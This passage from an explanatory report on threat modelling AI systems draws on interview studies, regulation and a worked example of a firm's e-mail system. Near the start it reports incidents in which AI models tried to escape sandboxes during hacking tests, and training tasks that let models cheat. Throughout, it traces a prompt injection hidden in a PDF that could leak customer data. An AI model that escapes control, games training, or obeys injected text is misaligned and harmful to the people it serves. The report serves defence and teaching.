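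| Pauses | Paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold | Paused external hacking tests, briefly paused internal ones, and paused riskier training environments for several weeks |
| Isolation | Separate virtual machines for risky code, with two independent layers of network control | Stronger isolation for high-risk internal tests, and attempts by its own models to break out |
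| Monitoring | A system that checks the reasoning and actions of its more capable models during tests and tool-using training | A classifier that blocks attempts to escape, ends the task and alerts a person |
| Stopping a test | Responders should pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes of a severe alert. New rules cover who may stop or restart work | Partners must end a test when the model leaves its permitted scope |
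| Preparing a test | Regular automated attacks on its own controls | Partners must confirm the isolation before every test, check that the task is solvable and state what is off limits |
| Training the models | More reward for reporting a broken task or stopping safely | Tighter rules for dismissing warnings about flawed training tasks |

OpenAI also advises other organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction, that it proceeds one step at a time, and that human limits on attention and coordination will slow it down, though it does not say that it had held all of these assumptions itself. Anthropic is more specific about its mistakes. In its later assessment, it says that its pre-release testing did not anticipate the incidents, and that it had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was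 real. It also withdrew the part of its July explanation that said the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. It now thinks their reasoning was biased towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it.

OpenAI says its response required substantial engineering effort, with significant cost and delays to its research. It gives no figure, and nobody knows what the same changes would have cost a year earlier, so the incident does not settle the dispute about late fixes. It does show that OpenAI had to redesign its defences while other work was delayed.

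The omission is easy to repeat on a smaller scale. The firm with the e-mail system might protect the live version carefully, then test a new model on a copy that contains real customer e-mails but has no checks on the output. A threat model that covers only the live system would miss the risks in that copy.

### Relying on developers' own motivation

Developers who care about the subject can act when a change is easiest to make, and they can deal with problems that no rule mentions. One participant in Lee and colleagues' study described a team that dropped a product idea because users had not agreed to that use of their data. Nobody had clearly defined whether such use was allowed, but the team decided it was wrong.

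But only five of the 35 gave this kind of motive, and those who pushed for more than the minimum often felt it made them unpopular. A designer joked that her job was to be "the buzzkill". An organisation that relies on such people also loses its threat modelling when they leave. Lee and colleagues suggest simulated attacks and educational games to make the benefits more concrete, though their study did not test either. An easier step is for managers to count agreed mitigations as finished work when they judge a developer's performance. This would directly address the complaint about promotions, but there is no evidence yet on how well it works for AI teams.

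### Release gates

A release gate is an internal check that a product must pass before launch. It could require, for example, a current threat model with an owner for every serious threat. This gives the product owner a reason to do the analysis, because the product can't launch without it. Some of Lee and colleagues' participants said they took privacy seriously because a separate team would otherwise reject their product.

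In the same interviews, however, seven participants complained of time spent proving that they met the requirements, and six described colleagues who saw no reason to do more once a product was compliant. The Dutch organisations had found that compulsory threat modelling can turn into a formality.

Anthropic's post describes a gate in unusual detail, although it was for models' training tasks and not threat models. In April 2026 the company stopped all changes to these tasks for about a month. Reviewers flagged more than 10% of them for faults such as letting a model cheat, and each flagged task had to pass a new review before returning to use. The gate caught problems that the earlier system had let through. But reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and flawed tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

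A gate for threat models would have the same weakness if reviewers only checked that the document exists. They could instead pick one AI-specific threat and ask the developers to show which mitigation stops it. The product owner should also have to pass a first gate before the team starts building, because by launch day design flaws are hardest to change and everyone involved wants approval.

### Outside rules

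Laws and standards give people a stronger argument for early analysis than their own opinion. Compliance was by far the most common motive in the privacy interviews, and 51% of the AI security providers in DSIT's survey said that legislation would help them expand their services, though they would profit from such a law. But companies treat following the written rules as the whole job, and rules that take years to agree on will lag behind new attacks.

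Three documents matter most in the UK and the EU, and they demand less on threat modelling than people sometimes assume.

| Document | What it requires | Force | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI | Developers and operators analyse threats and manage the risks. Threat modelling should include regular reviews and cover AI-specific attacks such as data poisoning and membership inference | Voluntary | Published 31 January 2025 |
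| ETSI EN 304 223 | Threat modelling in the design phase that covers AI-specific attacks, including membership inference | A standard, binding only where a contract or law adopts it | Published December 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Resilience to attacks, with no mention of threat modelling | Law, for high-risk systems only | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

The UK code requires ("shall") anyone who chooses to follow it to analyse threats, and recommends ("should") that the analysis cover AI-specific attacks. Organisations also have to repeat the analysis when they add or change a setting that creates new risks. Developers who can't resolve a threat have to tell the system's operators, who can then include it in their own threat models. This would help the firm with the e-mail system, which cannot inspect its supplier's model.

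ETSI, a European standards body, built on the UK code with a technical specification in April 2025 and then a European standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). The trade publication AI News reports that organisations "must" do the design-phase analysis, but this applies only to those that adopt the standard. The Estonian standards body's catalogue (EVS, 2025) lists no EU directive or regulation connected with it. DSIT plans to update the UK code to match the standard.

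Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants, to withstand outsiders' attempts to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the measures must address data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. A provider can hardly choose suitable measures without analysing the threats, but the analysis can take any form. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply first to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and later to AI in regulated products such as machinery.

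A system that writes market reports probably falls outside the high-risk category, so none of the three documents requires the firm to do a threat model, but a large customer could. DSIT asked security providers about strong client interest, and just under half attributed it partly to contractual obligations. A product owner who might lose a contract has a reason to find two hours for the analysis.

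## Bringing security and AI expertise together

Setting aside two hours for threat modelling achieves little if nobody at the session can work out what a sentence hidden in a PDF would do to the system. That takes knowledge of both attacks and AI models, but AI developers and security staff often have only one of the two. Both groups may also know too little about their own system, including where its data comes from and what the supplier does with that data. Staff training will not fill these gaps, so somebody has to ask the people who built or bought the system.

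### What AI developers know about attacks

Most research on developers' knowledge concerns adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on models that learn from data and defences against those attacks. The attacks include data poisoning, model extraction, and evasion, in which the attacker slightly alters an input so that the model misclassifies it.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews at 28 organisations with the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure, who were sometimes the same person. Only 5 of the 28 said they had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. Of the 25 that gave a clear answer about tools, 22 said they lacked the right ones to secure their models. Ten of the 28 were cybersecurity companies, so the average organisation at the time probably knew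 even less.

A year later, *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (Boenisch, Battis and colleagues, 2021) reported an online survey of people who work with machine learning. The survey briefly explained each of four attacks, so that nobody would mark one as unknown just because they didn't recognise its name. Even so, 24% of respondents had heard of none of the four, according to a literature review, *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025). Almost two thirds of respondents rated security as important or very important.

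Later papers give different sizes for this survey. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) gives 83 respondents, while *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) gives 72, so the 24% is about 17 or 20 people. Boenisch and colleagues also found that awareness rose with years of experience in machine learning but not with academic education, so a team can't assume that a developer with a doctorate knows the attacks.

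Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, asked 15 people at small European companies to draw their systems and explain what could go wrong. The participants knew machine learning well, but they were familiar with few of the attacks on it and often confused them with ordinary security problems. For example, someone might start a sentence about evasion and finish it with cryptographic keys. However, they thought about the whole workflow around a model, which suits threat modelling because an analyst does the same with a data flow diagram. Academic researchers tend to study the model in isolation.

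*Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed explanation of why developers know so little. It draws on interviews with 21 data scientists and engineers, recruited on a freelancing platform without mention of security, so the sample did not favour people interested in it. Nearly half did not know about attacks on models, and only one had implemented a defence. Projects, company training and university courses had rarely required them to learn the subject. Some had come across it by chance in a podcast or blog.

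A few participants knew about the attacks but misunderstood what an attacker would need. One worked for a company that let outsiders send inputs to its models. He thought evasion was possible only for somebody who had broken into the company's internal systems, but an attacker could use the same public connection as any customer. This kind of misunderstanding is arguably worse than not knowing about the attack, because a developer who has it would confidently leave a real threat off the list.

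None of these samples is large or representative, and the researchers asked mainly about attacks that were prominent before language models became common in business software. Their percentages are therefore poor estimates of what developers know in 2026. But the pattern is hard to dismiss, because four groups of researchers found it with different methods. It is also consistent with the comment from the developer at the e-mail firm, who called prompt injection an eye-opener.

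### What security staff know about models

Security specialists bring assumptions from ordinary software to AI systems. Many of the analysts Kumar and colleagues interviewed expected the algorithms in popular machine learning libraries to be already secure against attacks of this kind. The researchers suggest that the analysts were used to thoroughly tested software libraries from large companies.

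*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence from interviews with 25 people at 17 organisations who monitor company networks and respond to attacks. The interviews ran from January 2025 to April 2026. The researchers deliberately left prompt injection and data poisoning off their prepared list of risks to discuss, but many participants raised these attacks anyway. One had found a badly configured AI assistant that gave him access to all employees' salaries.

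Many of the same people admitted that they did not understand what language models can do. One security engineer used them daily but was "not really sure what they do in the background". These participants often knew the names of the attacks, and some had seen demonstrations, but without that understanding they would have had trouble predicting how an attack would work in a particular system.

For example, almost all the participants thought that running a model on the organisation's own servers easily reduces the risk of leaking data. That is a sensible response to distrust of the supplier. But if the e-mail firm moved its model in-house, the hidden sentence in the PDF would work just as well, because the attacker's text would still reach the model. One participant, whose job was to test his employer's systems by attacking them, warned that a model on local servers is still a target.

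Thurner and colleagues interviewed only people with experience of language models, and the volunteers were probably more interested in these models than their coworkers were. Awareness of prompt injection among security staff in general may therefore be lower than the interviews suggest. The researchers asked about using the models in security work and did not give anyone a system to analyse.

### What both groups may not know about their own system

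Even a team that understands attacks and models needs facts about its own system, and there may be nobody who has them all. Several data scientists told Mink and colleagues that they did not know how their data had been collected or processed. A data engineer knew little about how the models would use the data. Some participants treated data as safe because it came from inside the company or from a client, without knowing whether anyone had checked it.

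Data poisoning exploits this division of labour. The attacker tampers with data during collection, a different team trains the model, and the harm appears only once customers are using the model.

Organisations also overlook risks from their suppliers. Of the 28 organisations that Kumar and colleagues interviewed, 10 used models that another company hosted and 16 built theirs with ready-made toolkits. When asked to name the one attack that would harm them most, none chose an attack on the supply chain. They may still have considered it a risk, since they could name only one attack. But one respondent said the organisation expected its provider to supply robust algorithms.

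Documentation could fill part of this gap. A model card is a short, standardised description of a model, including its training and known limitations. In a 2022 study that Appel summarises, fewer than half of the models examined had one, and fewer than 20% of the cards had anything in the section on risks and limitations. Existing model card standards also leave out security, so Appel proposes adding a section for it. That section would help a team choose a model, but it would not cover which internal records the model can reach, because the supplier doesn't know that.

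### Whether a security background makes people more alert

Kakkad and colleagues surveyed 12 professionals in security and machine learning, and report that people with experience or education in security, or an education in privacy, were more concerned about attacks on models. Their numbers can't support this finding, which would otherwise be a good argument for having a security specialist at every session.

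Kakkad and colleagues used Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples. The test assumes that people's backgrounds have no connection with their answers, then adds the probability of the observed result to the probabilities of every other result that is no more likely. The total is the p-value, and researchers conventionally call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Kakkad and colleagues calculated only the probability of the observed result, which is smaller than the p-value whenever another possible result is equally likely or less likely.

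For example, 7 of the 12 people had security education. There are 792 ways to choose 7 people from 12. Of these, 28 produce the observed table of answers, which gives the reported 0.035 (28/792). Another 29 produce less likely tables. The p-value includes both groups, so it is 57/792, or 0.07.

| Background | Value in the paper | Full test on the same answers |
|---|---|---|
| Work experience in security | 0.017 | 0.80 |
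| Education in security | 0.035 | 0.07 |
| Education in privacy | 0.001 | 0.73 |

None of the three results is significant, and the value for privacy is miscalculated, since the researchers' own formula gives 0.18. The answers also don't clearly point in the direction the researchers claim. Only one of the seven people with a security education chose the strongest answer, "extremely relevant", compared with three of the five without one. It is also unclear which question they were answering, because the paper describes the answers as views on the relevance of security, but the question with that number asks whether machine learning is essential.

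A sample of 12 could reveal only a very large difference, so the corrected figures don't show that a security background is useless either. The survey of 139 practitioners is better evidence. According to Mink and colleagues, it found that prior knowledge of machine learning security influenced how concerned people were about attacks. That doesn't show that such knowledge helps people find threats in a diagram.

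### Why workforce figures do not settle the matter

Surveys of the whole security profession have much larger samples, but they measure staffing shortages rather than gaps in AI expertise. ISACA's annual workforce survey, for example, covers matters such as vacancies and understaffed teams. Its shortage figures would include a vacancy for a network engineer but not a fully staffed team that has never analysed a language model.

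DSIT's market mapping counted 111 UK providers of AI security, up 68% from 66, which suggests that firms have more choice when hiring help. But a provider may sell monitoring software and never lead a threat modelling session, and the number of providers is a weak guide to how many skilled people they employ.

Mink and colleagues cite a survey of app developers in which fewer than a quarter had access to a security expert. Developers who involved one updated the security of their apps more often, but companies that pay for experts may also be more careful in other ways.

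### Ways to bring the knowledge into a team

The remedies below differ in cost and in which gap they fill. A security champion is a developer who spends part of their time on security and is the team's contact for it. In a capture-the-flag exercise, participants attack a deliberately vulnerable program to obtain hidden text, called the flag.

| Remedy | Main cost | What it needs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
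| Facilitator | One person's time to prepare and lead each session | Knowledge of security and the ability to adapt to the team | Dutch participants relied on facilitators but found good ones hard to train |
| Pairing a security engineer with a model developer | Several hours from two busy people | Access to both, and a real part of the system to work on | Microsoft paired experts with developers in 2002, alongside many other changes |
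| Short training | An hour or two from everyone | A teacher who can correct misunderstandings | Misconceptions survived a brief explanation in interviews with AI developers |
| Capture-the-flag exercise | About an hour each, plus the work of building it | A task that resembles the team's own threats | 15 students reported their opinions and took no knowledge test |
| Security champion | Regular hours from one developer | A willing person, and a manager who counts the work | Mink and colleagues recommend it but did not test it |
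| Shadowing a hired expert | The expert's fee and the team's hours | An expert who explains each step aloud | One Dutch participant thought that seeing the work once was nearly enough |

Pairing is the most promising of these for an AI system, because each person knows things the other doesn't. The developer shows how the system assembles a prompt, and the security engineer suggests text an attacker might put into it, which they can then try. Within an hour, the developer has seen an attack work or fail on familiar code, and the engineer has learned what the model receives.

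The best-known precedent is from Microsoft. In January 2002, the company stopped developing new software for two months and paired security experts with developers to fix known flaws, after a computer worm exploited one of its products. Its standard process for secure development grew out of this work. According to Kumar and colleagues, who worked there, reported vulnerabilities later fell by 45% between two versions of Windows and by 91% between two versions of Microsoft's database software. Those figures reflect the entire process, including new tools and reviews, so it is not known how much of the improvement came from pairing.

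Short training is cheaper per person and can reach a whole team. Outside AI, security staff in New York City's government applied brief training in threat modelling in their own work. Short training may not be enough for attacks on models, however. In interviews by Mink and colleagues, each participant received a definition and several examples, roughly what a short presentation would provide. Several still misunderstood what the attacker needed or which defences would work, and only a detailed discussion cleared this up. The three participants who had come across the subject at university could each name a threat, but none could describe a concrete defence.

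Knowing about security also doesn't guarantee that people act on it. Boenisch and colleagues describe earlier research in which computer science students writing software used security measures significantly more often only when the researchers explicitly asked for them. A course for the e-mail firm should therefore end by asking participants to trace one attack through the firm's own diagram while the teacher is still present.

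Kakkad and colleagues had 15 students practise with two capture-the-flag tasks of 15 minutes each, and conclude that the exercises engaged the students' interest. In one task, the students typed sentences into a program until it could sort products into categories with enough confidence. Twelve succeeded, and so learned something about how a model learns. In the other, the students had to poison a bakery chatbot's training data so that it would mistake one cookie for something else, and none of them managed it.

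After the tasks, more students agreed that such exercises are a good way to learn about machine learning, and more saw a connection between machine learning and security. Slightly fewer were enthusiastic about the exercises as a way to learn security. All 15 were volunteers who were already enthusiastic about security or these exercises, and 14 had used them before, so busy developers might be less patient. The firm could build a more relevant task from a test copy of its own system with invented customers, and challenge its developers to get one customer's figures into another's report.

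A security champion mainly addresses a team's isolation from security expertise. Participants in the study by Mink et al. learned a great deal from colleagues, who recommended papers and explained difficult ideas. But only one had colleagues who specialised in attacks on models, and nobody recalled the security team giving a talk at the informal events where departments presented their work. A champion could arrange such a talk and would know whom to ask when an unusual question came up, but would still have to learn the subject from somebody.

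Most small firms can't afford to hire experts permanently. One participant, who worked for a defence contractor, estimated that a team would need three or four specialists, costing millions of dollars a year in total. Paying one expert for a few days is more realistic. The expert can pass on some of their knowledge by analysing one part of the system while the developers watch, then correcting the developers' mistakes as they analyse the next part. If the expert works alone and sends a report, the firm gets a threat model but will need to pay again after the next big change to the system.

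A firm like the one with the e-mail system would probably do best to hire an expert for the first session and pair them with the developer who built the PDF processing.

### Who should attend a session on the e-mail system

The session needs people who can answer questions about every step from receiving a PDF to sending a report. The table lists six roles. In a small firm, one person may fill two of them, which also makes the discussion easier to manage.

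| Person | Questions to answer |
|---|---|
| Facilitator with security knowledge | What would an attacker try next? Which answers are guesses? |
| Developer of the PDF processing | Does the software extract text that a person can't see? Where does that text go in the prompt? Which outputs does the next step accept? |
| Developer of the customer records and reports | Can text from a PDF end up in a customer record? Which customers' records can the report-writing model read at once? |
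| Administrator of the Azure account | Which version of the model does the firm use, and who can change it? Will the supplier announce a replacement? How long does it keep the prompts? |
| Employee who deals with customers | Does anyone read a report before it leaves? Would they notice another customer's figures? |
| Product owner | What would a leak cost the firm? Who will make each agreed change, and when? |

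Suppose the facilitator begins by asking about the sentence in white text. (The answers here are invented.) The developer of the PDF processing confirms that the software extracts all text, visible or not, and places it directly after the firm's instructions, so the attacker's words reach the model. The facilitator then asks what the model can output. The developer first says it returns only a status, then remembers that it also writes metadata about the attachment, including a title.

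The other developer recognises the title because the system copies it into the customer's record so that staff can find the document later. The model that writes the reports reads that record. An attacker who can make the first model write an instruction into the title may therefore be able to influence the model that writes the reports. Neither developer is likely to find this route alone, since one knows what leaves the PDF processing and the other knows what enters the records. The facilitator can help them find it without knowing either fact, by continuing to ask where the text goes next.

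The group then has to find out how much damage the route allows. If the report-writing model can open only one customer's record at a time, the hidden instruction might spoil that customer's report but could not leak anyone else's figures. If the model can search all records, the leak is possible, and the product owner needs to hear this directly from the developers. The employee who deals with customers may add that staff check the layout of reports but never compare the figures with the source. If so, the firm should not count human approval as a strong mitigation.

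Some questions will go unanswered during the session. For example, the administrator may not know whether the supplier announces new versions of the model, and a guess would hide that gap. The facilitator should record each unanswered question as a task, with an owner and a due date.

A few weeks later, the firm can check whether the developers are ready to do more of the work themselves. The expert could give them a PDF that contains plausible but false sales figures and no instructions, and ask them to trace its effects without help. If they look for a hidden command, find none and declare the file safe, they have learned to recognise one attack and still need an expert for the others.

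## Fitting the analysis into the time available

A session with everyone who can answer questions about the e-mail system takes much of a small firm's development team away from other work, and an outside expert charges by the hour. So the firm has to work out how much of the system it can analyse in two hours, and what it risks by leaving the rest for later.

### Where the hours go

The analyst has one question to answer for each of the e-mail system's 166 element-threat pairs. The table shows how these questions follow from the mapping that Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen (2015) reproduce in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*. The last column covers only the four processes that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues analysed and the flows into and out of them.

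| Element | Questions for each | Whole system | Four processes and their flows |
|---|---|---|---|
| External entities | 2 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 0 |
| Processes | 6 | 10 × 6 = 60 | 4 × 6 = 24 |
| Data stores | 3 | 7 × 3 = 21 | 0 |
| Data flows | 3 | 27 × 3 = 81 | 10 × 3 = 30 |
| Total | | 166 | 54 |

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues list 11 flows for these processes, but the prepared customer records appear twice, because they leave one process and enter another. If each question takes two minutes, which is probably optimistic, the whole system would take about 5.5 hours and the narrower scope about 1.8 hours.

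The narrower scope fits a two-hour session because it leaves out 112 questions. It omits most of customer registration, the dashboard, every data store and the customers. A team using it would not ask what happens if someone registers under a false name or an employee edits a stored record.

The narrower scope also leaves out part of the route that a PDF's title might take through a customer's record to the model that writes reports. It includes the metadata leaving PDF processing and the customer records entering record preparation, but not the data store between them, so an analyst could examine both ends without noticing that they connect. Adding that data store takes three more questions, or about six minutes, and is probably the best use of the time left over.

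### How fast people find threats

Scandariato and colleagues measured the speed and accuracy of STRIDE in a university course. In the first two years, 41 master's students in ten teams analysed an online publishing system for newspapers. They had three lectures of two and a half hours, a four-hour lab session and about ten days to finish at home. Two security experts judged every threat the teams reported. In the third year, four more teams analysed a version of the system with added login and access controls, and one expert checked their work.

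Precision is the share of the reported threats that are real, and recall is the share of the real threats that the team finds.

| Average result | First two years | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Elements in the diagram | 14 | 47 |
| Person-hours per team, including writing up | 25 | 74 |
| Correct threats per person-hour, without writing up | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Precision | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Recall | 0.36 | 0.31 |

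Most of what the students reported was correct, but they missed about two thirds of the threats they could have found. The experts measured recall against a catalogue of threats to ordinary software, so the figures don't measure how many AI-specific threats a team would miss.

The third-year diagrams were about as large as the e-mail system's, which has 46 elements. Those teams spent roughly two thirds of their time finding threats, or about 12 hours for each of four people. At that pace, four people working together would need more than four minutes for each of the e-mail system's 166 questions, and about four hours even for the narrower scope. Experienced analysts should be faster, but the students had more training than most practitioners at Microsoft, who had at most two hours of training according to Scandariato and colleagues.

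At the students' speeds, a two-hour session with four people (eight person-hours) would produce between 4 and 14 correct threats, or fewer if the team also wrote them up. This range is rough because the third-year speed comes from only four teams, and its difference from the earlier speed was not statistically significant.

A longer session might not help much. The ten teams in the first two years found between 8 and 53 correct threats each, and those that spent more time did not find more. The students rated the method as fairly easy and seemed unaware of how much they had missed. Teams that considered threats harder to identify tended to find more, perhaps because they better understood what the task involved. A team that finishes early and feels confident therefore has little reason to assume its list is complete.

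### How experienced analysts choose where to look

Professional threat modellers often don't go through the questions in order. In *There are rabbit holes I want to go down*, Thompson, McLaughlin and colleagues (2024) watched 12 security experts from the medical device industry, where regulators require threat modelling. Each expert analysed two of three invented devices (an insulin pump, a surgical robot and a DNA sequencer), using any method they liked and taking up to 30 minutes per device.

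In 6 of the 24 analyses, the expert went through the components one by one, and in one, through connected pairs of components. In another 6, the expert followed use cases, which are tasks the device performs from start to finish, such as turning a surgeon's hand movement into a movement of the robot. In the remaining 11, the expert mixed these approaches or followed no recognisable order. Half of the experts changed their approach between the two devices.

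Possible harm to patients guided many of the experts' choices. One expert gave less attention to servers that only analysed data, because an attack on them would not affect what the robot did to the patient. Some experts began with a mitigation they knew from earlier work and only then considered what it would prevent. Nobody checked the finished analysis for gaps.

Thompson and colleagues did not measure how many threats the experts missed, so their study doesn't prove that the flexible approach works better than a checklist. The approach also relies on experience that developers new to AI security don't have. But following a use case suits the e-mail system, because a hidden instruction causes harm by passing from one component to the next. The firm could start by following a request for a report from the arrival of the PDF to the delivery of the report. This path crosses the data store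 that the narrower scope leaves out.

Afterwards, the facilitator can mark each element on the diagram that the team has discussed. This takes a few minutes and shows which elements the team missed. The team can then apply the STRIDE questions to the missed elements that could do the most harm.

There is some evidence for considering risk early. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) compared two techniques in an industrial case study. Participants who assessed risk first found twice as many high-priority threats and discussed in more detail whether an attack was feasible. Those who assessed risk last found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished early. The researchers found no difference in productivity, so assessing risk first may improve results without saving time.

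### Threat modelling in short development cycles

Many software teams work in sprints, which are short periods, often two weeks long, in which they design, build and test a small set of changes. These teams never have a finished design to analyse, and an analysis that takes several days uses up much of a sprint.

*Challenges and Experiences with Applying Microsoft Threat Modeling in Agile Development Projects* (Cruzes, Jaatun and colleagues, 2018) reports 21 challenges from five projects at one company. Most of those missing from earlier research arose when teams decided which assets needed protection or dealt with the results after the meeting. *Adopting threat modelling in agile software development projects* (Bernsmed, Cruzes and colleagues, 2021) combines four studies: observations of five teams, interviews with eight people from four organisations, a survey of 45 students, and interviews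 with seven teams at a single organisation. It also describes threat modelling as hard to introduce in agile teams. The two papers share several authors and cover few organisations, so they are better evidence of which problems exist than of how common those problems are.

*Collaborative Security Risk Estimation in Agile Software Development* (Tøndel, Jaatun and colleagues, 2019) reports that agile teams generally don't continuously assess security risks to prioritise security work. The paper studies Protection Poker, a lightweight technique in which the team estimates risks together. The e-mail firm could use a quick estimate like this to decide which of the next sprint's changes need a closer look.

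Practitioners usually recommend short sessions. *Agile Threat Modelling*, a guide from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, advises teams to agree on the scope beforehand, limit each session to 90 minutes, and draw a different part of the system each time. *A Guide to Threat Modelling for Developers* also encourages starting simple, because a complete analysis at the beginning of a project does not fit how teams work.

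This advice makes the analysis easier to schedule, but it doesn't reduce the number of questions. At two minutes per question, a 90-minute session covers 45 questions, so the whole e-mail system needs four sessions, or about eight weeks at one session per two-week sprint. At the students' pace, the team would need eight or nine sessions, or about four months, and the part it analysed first might have changed by then.

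### When to repeat the analysis

Developers can't repeat even a short analysis after every change, and AI coding tools are increasing the number of changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 to double output with AI. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review. The monthly average per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

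The number of reviewers grew more slowly than the number of pull requests, so each reviewer handled about twice as many as before. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

The company encouraged AI use unusually strongly. He and colleagues attribute only part of the increase to the tools, and they found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed. That is reassuring about obvious faults, but a new route for prompt injection could go unnoticed until someone exploited it.

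*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports more mixed results on review from a larger dataset, with 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. The rate of human review was lower for pull requests with traces of AI use, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. Human comments per thousand lines of code fell for all types of pull request, including those without traces of AI use.

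Both studies show why threat modelling needs a way to filter pull requests, although neither measured threat modelling itself. Seven developers working at the company's 2026 pace would produce about 310 pull requests a month. Spending five minutes on each to decide whether it affected the threat model would take about 26 hours a month, which the overstretched security teams that Verreydt and colleagues studied could hardly have spared.

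Black Duck, a software security company, suggests asking whether a sprint has changed the assets, the security controls, the attack surface (the places where an attacker can get in) or the likely attackers. If nothing has changed, the team can leave the threat model alone. This is a sensible filter for ordinary software, but it can fail for an AI system. When a supplier replaces a model, a developer could honestly answer "no" to all four questions, even though the new model may follow hidden instructions more often.

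The triggers below are suggestions for a system like the firm's, and nobody has tested whether they catch the changes that matter most.

| Trigger | What might have changed | Can software detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | How often the model follows hidden text | Yes, if the firm sets the version itself or the service reports it. Otherwise the firm depends on notices and repeated tests |
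| New tool | What the model can do after a successful injection | Yes, if developers register all tools in one file |
| New data source | Who can put text into the prompt | Partly. Software can detect a new connection, but not a new kind of document arriving through an old one |
| New permission | Which records an attacker could reach | Usually, by comparing the current permissions with a saved list |
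| New use of an output | How much harm a false output can do | Rarely. A developer has to report it |
| Less human checking | Whether anyone would notice an error | Rarely, though very fast approvals are a warning sign |

When software can detect a trigger, a script could open a ticket and assign it to the developer responsible for that part of the system. The e-mail firm's developers asked Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues for this kind of connection to their existing tickets, and for clear ownership. One said the connection "alone would make a huge difference", although the developers had not yet tried it.

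The firm could detect changes in the model's behaviour by regularly sending the same 50 malicious PDFs through a test copy of the system. If the number that succeed rises from one to ten, the team should review the threat model, but a rise from one to two could easily be chance.

### What each way of saving time can miss

Software can also draft part of an analysis, but people still have to check the draft, so the team needs to decide where to spend its time. Each approach in the table saves time by leaving something out.

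| Approach | What the team leaves out | Failure it invites | Precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage by risk | Threats that look minor | A wrong first guess removes a serious threat before anyone studies it | Have a second person question the lowest-ranked threats |
| Narrow scope | Parts outside the chosen boundary | An attack passes through one of those parts | Include the data stores that connect AI-assisted processes |
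| Reusable models | Designs the team has analysed before | The team copies old answers that don't fit the new system | List the differences before copying anything |
| Short, frequent sessions | A view of the whole system | Nobody notices a threat that spans two sessions | Keep one shared diagram and regularly follow a use case across it |
| Changes only | Parts that have stayed the same | A new part makes an old one dangerous | Recheck everything the affected model can read and do |

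Reusing answers can save a lot of time even within a single system. The students in Scandariato and colleagues' study used reduction, a technique from Microsoft's documentation. Analysts examine a group of similar elements once and apply the result to all of them. If the e-mail system's 27 flows fell into six groups, the number of questions about flows would drop from 81 to 18, and the total from 166 to 103.

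The difficulty is deciding which elements are similar. Two flows leave PDF processing, one carrying attachment metadata and the other the processing status. Both carry short text between the same kinds of components. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, in one of the methods they tried, treated the metadata as a possible leak of sensitive information but not the status, which contains too little. A team that grouped the flows and examined only the status would miss the title in the metadata, which can carry an attacker's instruction. For AI systems, it is therefore safer to group flows by who can influence their content and which model receives it than by the technology that transports them.

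Once a team has a complete threat model, analysing only the changes to a system probably saves the most time, but the team can miss how a new part interacts with the old ones. If the firm lets the report-writing model search the web for market news, the change adds one external entity and two data flows, one for the search terms and one for the results. Covering these and the report-writing process takes 14 questions, or about half an hour at two minutes each.

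The model has the customer's records in its prompt, so its searches could leak them. An attacker could hide text in a web page to make the model search for a phrase containing the customer's sales figures, and the search would send those figures outside the firm. The team may judge the search terms harmless because they contain only product names, and it will find this threat only if it also looks at what the model could read before the change.

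In its first two-hour session, the firm could follow a report request through the whole system. A second, 90-minute session could cover customer registration and the most harmful of the unmarked elements. After that, a half-hour review for each trigger should be enough for most changes. Any element the team hasn't examined should stay marked on the diagram, with a date and the name of the person who will examine it.

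## Choosing a method, a threat catalogue and tools

Short sessions and half-hour reviews are useful only if the team asks questions that help it find the threats that matter. Microsoft's engineers devised the STRIDE method for ordinary software, and practitioners disagree about whether teams working on AI systems need a different method or only need to learn some new attacks.

### The case for keeping STRIDE

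Shostack (2026) argues in *PHANTOM-B* that the four questions still organise the analysis when part of the system is a language model, and that ordinary data flow diagrams need no new symbols to represent it. His example diagram shows the site that supplies the model as another box with an arrow.

Dandy, who works at Shostack's firm, writes in *Why threat modeling is the technique that survives AI disruption* that clients' engineers would spend an afternoon on an AI threat catalogue and repeatedly find threats they already knew or already handled through STRIDE. Other findings were academic or impossible to act on. Afterwards, the engineers had little appetite for more threat modelling.

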